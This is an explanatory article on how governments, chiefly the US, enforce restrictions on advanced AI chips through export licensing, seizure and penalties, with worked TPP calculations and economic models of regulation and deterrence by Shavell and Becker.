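# Proactive and Reactive Enforcement of Compute Restrictions: Licensing, Chip Seizures and Penalties on Data Centres

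## Compute restrictions and the two ways of enforcing them

Compute restrictions are legal limits on who may buy, move, hold or use the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or on how much computing anyone may do with them. "Compute" means both computing power and the chips that supply it. In the best-known restriction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, began in October 2022 to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. A government can enforce such limits proactively, by stopping a violation before it happens, or reactively, by imposing consequences after one is detected. The US does both, and much of the policy dispute is about how far each can be relied on.

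### AI chips and why governments restrict them

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers and add up the results. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, spend most of their computing time on this arithmetic, and the chip has hundreds of small units that do it in parallel. The H100, a common yardstick in this field, has 528 of these units in its version for large servers (Nvidia, 2022). The American company Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, fitting 80 billion transistors onto 814 square millimetres of silicon. Developers of leading models link thousands of these chips together in a data centre.

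Governments can regulate chips more easily than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, which anybody can copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to four properties. Large-scale training is detectable because it needs a building full of hardware and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold from a buyer. Computing power is quantifiable. Very few firms make the chips or the machines that produce them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide producing chips finer than the 14-nanometre generation, with TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominating advanced production.

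These properties hold better for the hardware than for how people use it. Ansari observes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models could be dangerous while needing little compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

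### The main kinds of restriction

The most developed kind is the export licence requirement, which makes a transaction unlawful unless the government has approved it first. Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods with both civilian and military uses, whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance, its destination and the identity of the buyer. Since November 2023 the rules have also taken into account where the buyer is headquartered, because a Chinese company could otherwise buy chips through a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that exporters need a licence to supply a firm operating anywhere if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

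Other rules impose duties that depend on the amount of compute used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act does not forbid training at that scale, but it requires the developer to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on developers of large models and operators of very large clusters, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari lists four gaps in such thresholds: a developer can improve an existing model with a little extra training, transfer abilities from a larger model, enlarge a model after its initial training, or do the heavy computing when the model is used instead of during training.

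International caps exist only as proposals. The "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, as Ansari describes it, would put a tamper-proof limit on chips so that they halt after a set number of operations. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both proposals depend on metering or verification technology that, according to Ansari, nobody has yet built to the necessary standard.

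### How the US rules measure a chip

A licence requirement based on performance needs a number, and the US number is total processing performance (TPP). BIS set out the formula in the Federal Register (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication, so a chip scores higher for handling longer, more precise numbers at the same rate. The exporter adds up the results for every processing unit on the chip and, if the chip works at several bit lengths, uses the highest total.

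The H100 shows how this works. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a figure that Nvidia's current product page repeats. That rate assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that exploits zeros in the data and doubles the advertised speed, and the US formula excludes it. Halving the figure leaves 989.5 trillion. The datasheet already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so only the bit length remains:

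989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. At 64 bits it performs 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,288, but only the highest score counts. The H100's score is more than three times the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800. A second test covers smaller chips that a buyer might combine in quantity. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls under the strictest category if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. The H100's ratio is about 19.

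TPP measures a chip's speed, whereas the EU threshold is based on the total operations used in training. A single H100 running at its full 16-bit rate would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The two rules therefore require different evidence. An official can read a chip's TPP off a datasheet, but the training total depends on how many chips a developer used, for how long and how efficiently.

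### Proactive and reactive enforcement

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring detects what people are using compute for, as when a cloud company's billing records show a customer running thousands of chips for weeks. Verification checks whether a claim of compliance is true, for example through an inspector's visit. Enforcement constrains or penalises conduct that breaks the rules. Ansari divides it into proactive enforcement, "preventing violations before they occur", and reactive enforcement, "imposing consequences after detection".

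The distinction between proactive and reactive enforcement predates those terms. Sastry and colleagues had already defined enforcement as a regulator's capacity "to prevent or respond to violations of rules". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "ex ante rules" with "post hoc adjudication" as ways of securing compliance.

Whether a measure is proactive or reactive depends on what the law defines as the violation. If a government prohibited only the training of a dangerous model, a prosecutor could act only after somebody had trained one or tried to. If it also prohibited unlicensed shipments of chips, the prosecutor could act against a shipment, perhaps months before any training began. That prosecution would be reactive with respect to the shipment but preventive with respect to the model. Sastry and colleagues point out that regulators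 can also withhold compute either to stop actors who seem likely to break the rules or to penalise past violations. BIS commonly responds to past conduct with a denial order, which blocks future transactions by barring a person or company from taking part in exports under the EAR.

Both forms also depend on the other two functions. A licensing officer has to judge whether the buyer on the application is the real buyer, and a regulator has to find a violator before imposing a fine. Hardware might eventually do some of the enforcement. Sastry and colleagues describe modified chips that could refuse certain workloads or respond automatically after a violation, though they call such mechanisms "highly speculative".

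### One chip from factory to rented use

The tools available to a government change as a chip moves. The table sets out the main ones under US rules.

| Where the chip is | Before a violation | After a violation or an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Checks on the chip's designer | Fine or prosecution |
| Border | Export licence | Seizure; prosecution of the exporter |
| Data centre | Screening of the buyer; licence for a change of use | Inspection, then a fine, denial order or prosecution |
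| Rented use | Screening of the customer | Cutting off access; fine; refusal of further chips |

A chip manufacturer such as TSMC works from a customer's design and may not know where the finished chips will go, so a firm could order AI chips for a banned buyer and describe them as something else. BIS addressed this in January 2025 with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under the resulting rules, certain advanced chips from a designer outside the "approved" or "authorized" categories count as controlled data-centre chips unless the parties can show otherwise. A rule of November 2026 narrowed the ways of rebutting that presumption, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

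The exporter of a controlled chip applies to BIS for a licence. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, the applicant must state the total TPP of each item and attach a purchase order, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity ordered. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. As conditions of approval, the Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States, and requires the recipient abroad to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

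Licence requirements also expand or contract depending on where officials suspect diversion, meaning the movement of lawfully sold chips to a forbidden buyer, place or use. The November 2026 rule added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing that risk, but exempted qualifying buyers with US headquarters, subject to reporting. Licence requirements do not directly stop an exporter who never applies, but they make the shipment illegal, which gives officials grounds to seize it if they find it.

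Once the chip is in a data centre, the seller has finished screening the buyer, and the government needs a way to learn whether the chip has stayed there. It usually uses an end-use check, in which an official confirms that the goods' location and use match what the exporter declared. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now but limited by labour, because inspectors cannot watch every site continuously. An inspection that finds a rack of servers missing can lead to a fine, a denial order or a criminal case, though the inspection itself is not a penalty.

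Rented use is harder to control because the customer never takes possession of the chip. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Chinese companies could still reach advanced chips over a network despite the limits on physical sales to China. BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule in response, referring to "super intelligence (SI)" chips, a term that US documents of late 2026 use in place of AI. Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP, the combined rating of about 758 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Data centres that share work across a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a service between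 linked buildings.

The rule still regulates the chip rather than the rental contract. Morrison Foerster explains that it treats a switch to a restricted use as a new transfer, even if the operator holding the chips had no part in the original export. An operator who bought chips lawfully and later takes on a large Chinese tenant may therefore need a licence at that point. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters more to a company that must keep buying new chips than to one that already has all it needs.

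The operator can also suspend the customer's account, which is quicker than any of these measures. Ansari notes that cloud companies already use such access controls widely. Suspension leaves the hardware with its lawful owner and does not involve customs. But a customer suspended by one provider can try another in a less strict jurisdiction or split its work among several, and a company running its own chips has no provider to suspend it.

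### Seizure and forfeiture

Seizure means taking goods into official custody. Forfeiture is the later legal step that transfers ownership to the state. Seized chips therefore still have an owner, who can contest the government's claim and may get them back. In a civil forfeiture, the government proceeds against the goods themselves and needs no conviction. In a criminal forfeiture, a court orders the transfer as part of a convicted defendant's sentence.

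Seizure has features of both proactive and reactive enforcement, as Ansari distinguishes them. US export law treats an attempted violation as a violation, so an officer who stops a crate of undeclared H100s at an airport is responding to an offence. But the officer also stops the chips from reaching the prohibited buyer before the buyer can compute with them. If the shipment had gone through, fining the exporter a year later would leave the chips with the buyer.

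How much harm a seizure prevents depends on when it happens. Seizing chips at the port can prevent any use of them, although the buyer may find replacements. Seizing them from a working data centre prevents only their remaining use. If the user has already trained a model, taking the hardware does not undo that, because the user can copy the finished model elsewhere. Officials must also find the chips and have legal authority where they find them. US customs officers, for example, have no authority to remove servers from a data centre in Shenzhen.

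### Who enforces the US rules

BIS writes and administers the EAR, decides licence applications with other departments, and arranges end-use checks. It also has its own investigators and can impose civil fines and denial orders without a criminal conviction. Other parts of government can shape its rules. According to BIS's announcement of the November 2026 measure, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

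The Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations and must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. It can also ask the courts for forfeiture. Customs and Border Protection examines cargo at ports and airports and can detain or seize it. Homeland Security Investigations, which is in the same department as customs, investigates smuggling networks. One diverted shipment can therefore lead to a seizure by customs officers, a prosecution by the Justice Department and a civil penalty from BIS, each with its own standard of proof and timetable.

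## The case for blocking violations in advance through licensing

Under a licence requirement, an exporter must satisfy the government before the chips leave, and officials can refuse simply because they are unsure who the buyer is. In a prosecution, by contrast, the government must prove that the exporter broke the law, and doubt about the facts favours the defendant. The difference matters for AI chips because a seller often cannot tell at the time of sale where the chips will end up.

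### How an export licence works

The exporter first classifies the product. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a chip above the US performance thresholds falls into category 3A090.a of the control list, and a computer or assembly containing one falls into 4A090.a. The rules therefore cover such chips mounted in a server. They also cover such chips made in Taiwan, because the "foreign direct product rule" extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

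The exporter then looks at the destination, the buyer and the planned use, any of which can trigger the licence requirement. Whether the planned use triggers it depends on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask an obvious question.

An exporter that needs a licence applies through BIS's online system. BIS's January 2026 rule for Nvidia's H200, a chip with the H100's processing speed and more memory, shows how much an applicant may have to declare.

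| What the applicant declares | Main purpose | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's speed, memory and connections | Keeping out more powerful chips | An independent US laboratory |
| US sales and spare supply | Protecting American customers | The exporter's own records |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use | Keeping out forbidden users | The exporter, relying partly on the buyer |
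| Customer screening and a list of certain remote users | Preventing forbidden access over a network | The buyer |
| Physical security at the site | Preventing theft and diversion | The buyer |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a sample it picks from each batch. Its certificate is good evidence about the chips but contains no information about the buyer. To assess the buyer, BIS depends largely on information the exporter collects from that buyer, although BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications. A false statement in an application is itself a violation, so investigators can also use the application later as a signed record.

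Other departments take part in the decision. Executive Order 12981 of 1995 gave the Departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review applications and 30 days to make a recommendation. It also gave the government 90 days to decide or to refer a dispute to the President.

Reviewers apply a policy that depends on the item and the buyer. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and weigh the facts of the transaction. BIS expected its switch to case-by-case review for the H200 to add about 100 applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal.

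That switch covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This includes the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 (15,832), but excludes Nvidia's faster B200. The switch also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a dealer in a third country wants to re-export an H200 to China, or a Chinese company wants one for a subsidiary elsewhere, the presumption of denial still applies. Shipping from the United States allows the laboratory test to be done there.

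A licence can also impose duties that continue after delivery. If the licensed buyer rents out its H200s, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to an undisclosed user without BIS's authorisation. Once the chips are in China, BIS can no longer refuse the shipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 requirements as difficult to audit and enforce after export. Licensing works best at preventing violations before the chips leave, and the later duties rely on inspections and penalties.

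### US licensing policy since 2022

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They blocked leading American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The controls restricted chips based on both their processing speed and their interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections.

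CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds two errors in that design. BIS underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, and it relied too heavily on interconnect speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. In October 2023 BIS replaced the interconnect test with TPP and performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

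The most ambitious attempt at prevention came in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing to most of the world. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explained its three groups of countries in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion recorded at the time. The United States and 18 close partners would have had unrestricted access, and countries under an arms embargo would have had none. Buyers in the rest of the world would have had three routes:

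- They could import up to roughly 1,700 H100s' worth of computing power under an exception, with notice to BIS.
- They could apply for an ordinary licence, within a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s for each country.
- They could become a "verified end user", which meant passing a security review once instead of seeking a licence for every shipment.

The rule would have required verified users to account to BIS for all their chips twice a year and accept on-site inspections. It also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. There is therefore no direct evidence of whether worldwide licensing would have reduced diversion or what it would have cost.

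Policy towards China itself then loosened. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal-news site JD Supra. The January 2026 rule put this into effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in the BIS announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise obtain, and so help it develop better models.

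In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again for countries through which chips could be diverted to China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

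Malaysia shows why officials were concerned about countries that were not under embargo. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and other Chinese companies. Chinese firms could lawfully rent computing power abroad, so this growth is not evidence of smuggling. But it meant that very many chips could enter a country where BIS had little idea who would use them.

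Because the five-country requirement exempts buyers with US headquarters, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. The exemption leaves BIS with far fewer applications to review. It also rests on the assumption that an American parent will control its foreign sites better than a local owner would, or at least that the US government can punish the parent if it fails to.

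### Why supporters prefer prevention for chips

The main argument for prevention is that a diversion is hard to undo. A smuggler can divide a shipment among several buyers, and investigators then have to find the chips one batch at a time. Seizing the chips after a model is trained still has some value, because running the model for many users also takes a lot of computing power. But the owner can rent or buy other chips for that.

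Investigators have less time to stop a larger diversion. Suppose a buyer obtains 10,000 H100s, for about $300 million at the $30,000 per chip that Heim mentioned. If the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, they will complete 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in about 29 days. A buyer with 1,000 chips would need nearly ten months. Investigators might well catch the smaller buyer before the training finished, but they would have to catch the larger one within a month of the chips being switched on. The case for checking buyers in advance is therefore much stronger for large orders, which supports treating small and large purchases differently, as the Diffusion Rule did.

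Authorities can also punish a violation only if they can reach someone responsible for it. The company named on an export form may be a shell with few assets, and its owners may live in a country that will not extradite them. The chip designer could pay a large fine but may have sold in good faith. Refusing a licence works without finding an offender or recovering money, if the exporter obeys the refusal.

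### Shavell's comparison of regulation and liability

The economist Steven Shavell studied the general question of when a society should control a risk by regulating conduct in advance and when it should make people pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), he identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the parties can pay for the harm, whether they might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about accidents and private lawsuits, whereas chip diversion is usually deliberate and the government brings the case. The comparison is still useful because fines, like damages, influence conduct through what people expect to pay later.

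#### Knowledge of the risk

Liability has an advantage when private parties understand the danger better than officials do, because they can then adjust their precautions to it. A chip seller knows its customers' order histories and can notice when a new company with no data centre asks for 2,000 chips. The government may know from intelligence that the company is a front for a military laboratory, which the seller cannot discover. A licence application is one way to combine what the two know.

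Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that liability also draws on what victims know about how harm occurs, and that regulation may be better when the state has to work to find this out. A diverted chip injures nobody who would notice and complain. The seller has been paid, and the buyer has good reason to keep quiet. This favours licensing, though less clearly if the only evidence in an application comes from a dishonest buyer.

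#### Ability to pay and the chance of escape

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the next two considerations into a single expression. Let *x* be what a party spends on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of harm after that spending, and *h* the size of the harm. The best outcome for society comes from minimising

*x + p(x)h*

A party facing only liability minimises something else:

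*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the probability that anyone sues the party for the harm, and *y* is the value of the party's assets. Min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since nobody can pay more than they own. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the party takes too few precautions.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. A chip reseller has $20 million in assets, which is the most it can lose. A planned sale has a 10% chance of reaching a forbidden buyer and causing $1 billion of harm, and the government catches one offender in five. Every $1 million the reseller spends on checking buyers halves the risk. The first million cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, preventing $50 million of expected harm. But it reduces the reseller's own expected loss only from $400,000 to $200,000, so the reseller spends nothing on checks. Spending up to $6 million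 would be worthwhile for society, because even the sixth million prevents about $1.6 million of expected harm.

A larger fine cannot close this gap. Shavell's later article gives the standard correction for offenders who sometimes escape, which is to divide the harm by the probability of liability. In the example, the fine would be $5 billion, or 250 times what the reseller owns. Prison can deter people who have no money, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for this problem, alongside safety regulation and minimum asset requirements. But a government can only imprison people it can reach. Both considerations strongly favour licensing for small intermediaries abroad, but they are much less persuasive for Nvidia or a large American cloud company, which has assets, offices and future business that the US government can threaten.

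#### Administrative cost

Shavell's analysis tends to favour liability on administrative costs, because a liability system incurs them mainly when harm occurs, whereas a regulator generally has to deal with the harmless cases as well. BIS estimates that its general application form takes 29.7 minutes to submit, but screening a foreign buyer's customers or arranging a laboratory test takes far longer, and BIS needs licensing staff to examine the results. The expense is easier to justify for AI chips than for most goods because a single large order can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so one review covers a great deal of computing power.

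#### What the model implies for chips

Shavell concluded that where these problems exist, it is generally best to use both regulation and liability. In the model, the regulator cannot see how much risk each party poses, so it sets one standard for everybody, based on the average. Under regulation alone, low-risk parties take more care than is worthwhile and high-risk parties take too little. Adding liability leads some parties to go beyond the required standard, so the regulator can set it lower. Regulation alone does just as well only when offenders are so unlikely to be sued, or have so few assets, that liability has no useful effect.

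On this reasoning, a government should require more in advance from companies it cannot punish than from companies it can. The US-headquarters exclusion in the November 2026 rule roughly follows that pattern, though nationality is a crude measure because a rich Singaporean company with a large American business may be easier to punish than a small American start-up.

Shavell also makes an assumption that favours licensing, which is that parties must meet the regulatory standard before they can act at all. A factory may be unable to open without a permit, but a smuggler can ship chips without a licence or obtain one by lying. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports licensing most clearly for sellers who will comply with a refusal. For others, licensing needs to be backed by customs checks and penalties, and its value depends on how much smuggling this enforcement catches.

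### Proposals to keep chips in monitored sites

An export licence controls the transfer of chips. Some researchers propose also controlling where chips are for as long as they work. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would be a step in that direction. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The decision to allow an export would depend on the importing government's system of supervision as well as on the individual buyer.

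*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, proposes stricter rules. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that advocates halting the development of superintelligent AI. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where monitors could check how the operators used the chips. The agreement would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The cluster limit would help enforce the training limit, because a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even running continuously at its full 16-bit rate.

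Such an agreement would let inspectors identify violations earlier. Under today's export rules, an inspector who finds 500 chips in an undeclared building must work out who bought them, from whom and for what purpose. The proposed agreement would make their presence there a breach, whatever the owner intended to do with them. Monitoring would also cover chips that buyers acquired before the rules existed, which new export licences cannot do.

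In practice, the first inventory would be difficult to compile. In the ChinaTalk discussion, RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich compared checking data centres without knowing where they all are to finding "a needle in a haystack". Governments would need to trace years of past sales, and any country could leave some chips undeclared. The Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly accounting for verified companies would have built up part of the inventory, but the government abandoned the rule before the accounting began.

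The government of a country that hosts monitored chips could also expel the monitors and take over the machines. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. Monitoring would at least warn other countries of a takeover. Those countries would still have to disable the chips or respond quickly in some other way to prevent their use, so even this strongest form of prevention depends partly on enforcement after the breach.

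### Objections to licensing

Licensing burdens buyers who have done nothing wrong. After the five-country rule, experts told CNA that Southeast Asia's reputation and plans for AI could suffer (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, 2026). Singapore's government defended the country as a business hub with a strong rule of law, and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). American sellers may lose too. Patel argued that Nvidia could not redirect every restricted chip to Western customers, because the West had too few data centres to house them.

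Goodrich replied that companies with real demand would get authorised, and that industries usually oppose new oversight before adapting to it, as carmakers did with seatbelts. This is plausible for Microsoft or a state-backed Gulf company with a large legal department. Goodrich conceded that many smaller national operators might not qualify, and questioned whether some of them should be building AI data centres at all. A government that wants its own computing capacity is unlikely to accept that answer from Washington. The better defence of the five-country rule is that Singapore and Malaysia can reduce its burden by supervising chips themselves, if BIS will relax the requirement in return. So far the rule's threats are clearer than its rewards. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

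Delay is a separate problem, because chips lose value as faster ones appear. Reviews can run past the official 90-day limit because time spent waiting for an applicant's answers does not count towards it, and staff shortages can lengthen the process further. Approving a trusted buyer once can avoid repeated waits. Heim explained that before the Diffusion Rule, Microsoft needed a licence for each shipment to the United Arab Emirates, whereas verified status would have let it build in many countries under a single authorisation. But one mistaken approval then lets many shipments through, so verification needs continuing checks to be safe.

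Critics also say that licensing is too blunt. Heim, who broadly defended the purpose of the Diffusion Rule, called export control "a blunt tool". Chips improve quickly and more products gain AI functions, so a fixed performance threshold catches more and more ordinary hardware. The 2022 rule also let through chips that were nearly as useful as the ones it prohibited. Regulators can revise the threshold and exempt low-risk uses, as the November 2026 rule does for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. But revisions make it harder for companies to plan data centres. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government published a worldwide licensing system, declined to enforce it, and then imposed a different requirement on Malaysia.

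The most serious strategic objection is that restrictions encourage China to build its own chips, which no American licence can control. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. CSIS considers it the most dramatic demonstration that American officials had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. It is weaker evidence that the October 2022 controls caused the advance, because the phone appeared less than a year after them and Huawei had been under US export restrictions since 2019. Making a phone processor also does not show that a company can make large AI chips in quantity.

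The H200 policy is a partial test of whether American sales weaken China's incentive to develop alternatives, and the early signs suggested that they do not. When BIS eased its review policy in January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. The Chinese government may seek independence from American suppliers whether or not Washington grants licences, partly because Washington can withdraw them. In that case, refusing a licence still delays Chinese developers while domestic chips remain scarce or inferior, but the delay shrinks as those chips improve.

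## The case for punishing violations after they are detected

A licensing system makes lawful buyers wait while officials look for unlawful ones. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, covering every kind of controlled product, and took 62 days on average. Under a purely reactive system, sellers would judge for themselves whether a sale was lawful and could go ahead at once. The law would still forbid supplying certain buyers, and the government would heavily penalise anyone who supplied them.

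Until November 2026, exporters could generally supply AI chips to companies in Singapore and Malaysia without a US licence, but those companies broke the law if they passed the chips to a Chinese buyer without one.

Reactive enforcement can also bring in more money than it costs. Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that the enforcement office received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Those totals cover all controlled goods, not only chips. Revenue is also a poor measure of success, because the office would collect nothing if the threat of punishment deterred every violation.

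### Becker's model of deterrence

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, in a reprint). Becker supposed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. The value they expect from the offence is

*p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)*

Here *Y* is the gain from the offence, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and *p* is the chance of receiving it. *U* converts money into utility, a measure of how much the person values each outcome. A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average result, so *U* drops out and the expected profit is *Y − pf*. If the offender has no other profitable option, punishment deters when

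*pf ≥ Y*

Suppose a smuggler can gain $3 million by diverting a $10 million shipment (about 330 H100s at $30,000 each). A fine of twice the shipment's value, $20 million, deters the smuggler if the chance of punishment is at least 15%, because 15% of $20 million is $3 million. If the fine is four times the value, a 7.5% chance is enough. But if the smuggler has hidden the profit and has only $2 million that the government can reach, no fine is a deterrent, because even a smuggler certain to lose the $2 million would come out $1 million ahead.

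The chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection, because officials must also prove a case against somebody and collect the fine. If they detect 40% of diversions, prove a case in half of those and collect in half of the proven cases, *p* is 10%. At that level the $40 million fine would deter the smuggler and the $20 million fine would not.

Becker wanted to find the level of enforcement that costs society least, which is not necessarily the level that stops every offence. The total loss to society is

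*L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO*

*O* is the number of offences, *D* is the net harm they do, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the loss to society from the punishments, where *b* is society's loss divided by the offender's loss. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because the state gains what the offender loses. For prison it is above one, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

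The economic case for heavy fines is that catching more offenders takes investigators and courts, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders are risk-neutral, the government therefore does best to catch very few of them and fine them enormously. In the smuggling example, a 1.5% chance of punishment would be enough to deter smugglers if the fine were $200 million. However, offenders can't pay more than they own. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (1984), credit Becker with showing that the best fine for a risk-neutral offender equals the offender's entire wealth.

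Real offenders may not be risk-neutral. Doubling a fine while halving the chance of paying it leaves the average fine unchanged but makes the offence riskier, which deters cautious people and attracts those who like risk. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, and inferred that offenders on balance like risk. *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a survey of statistical studies, reports that most of them support a deterrent effect from the probability of punishment and, to a lesser degree, from its severity. The same pattern would appear if offenders could not pay a larger fine, whatever their attitude to risk. The studies used data from states, police regions, campuses and individuals, so they are only a loose guide to how a chip exporter would behave.

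### Penalties under US law

BIS's *Penalties* page lists the main sanctions for breaking the EAR.

| Sanction | When the government can use it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | After a violation, with no need for a conviction | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, per violation |
| Criminal penalty | After a conviction for a wilful violation | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |
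| Denial order after conviction | After a conviction for certain export, smuggling, espionage or related crimes | 10 years |
| Temporary denial order | To prevent an imminent or continuing violation | 180 days, renewable |

The fixed sum of $374,474 dates from January 2025. Agencies normally adjust such amounts for inflation every year, but Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that a government shutdown prevented publication of the price data they needed, so the 2025 amounts still apply. The fixed sum seldom matters for AI chips, because twice the transaction's value exceeds it once the transaction is worth more than $187,237, the price of about six H100s.

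In the smuggling example, the maximum civil fine for a single violation is $20 million, while the maximum criminal fine is $1 million. Prosecution is the more serious threat mainly because it can lead to prison.

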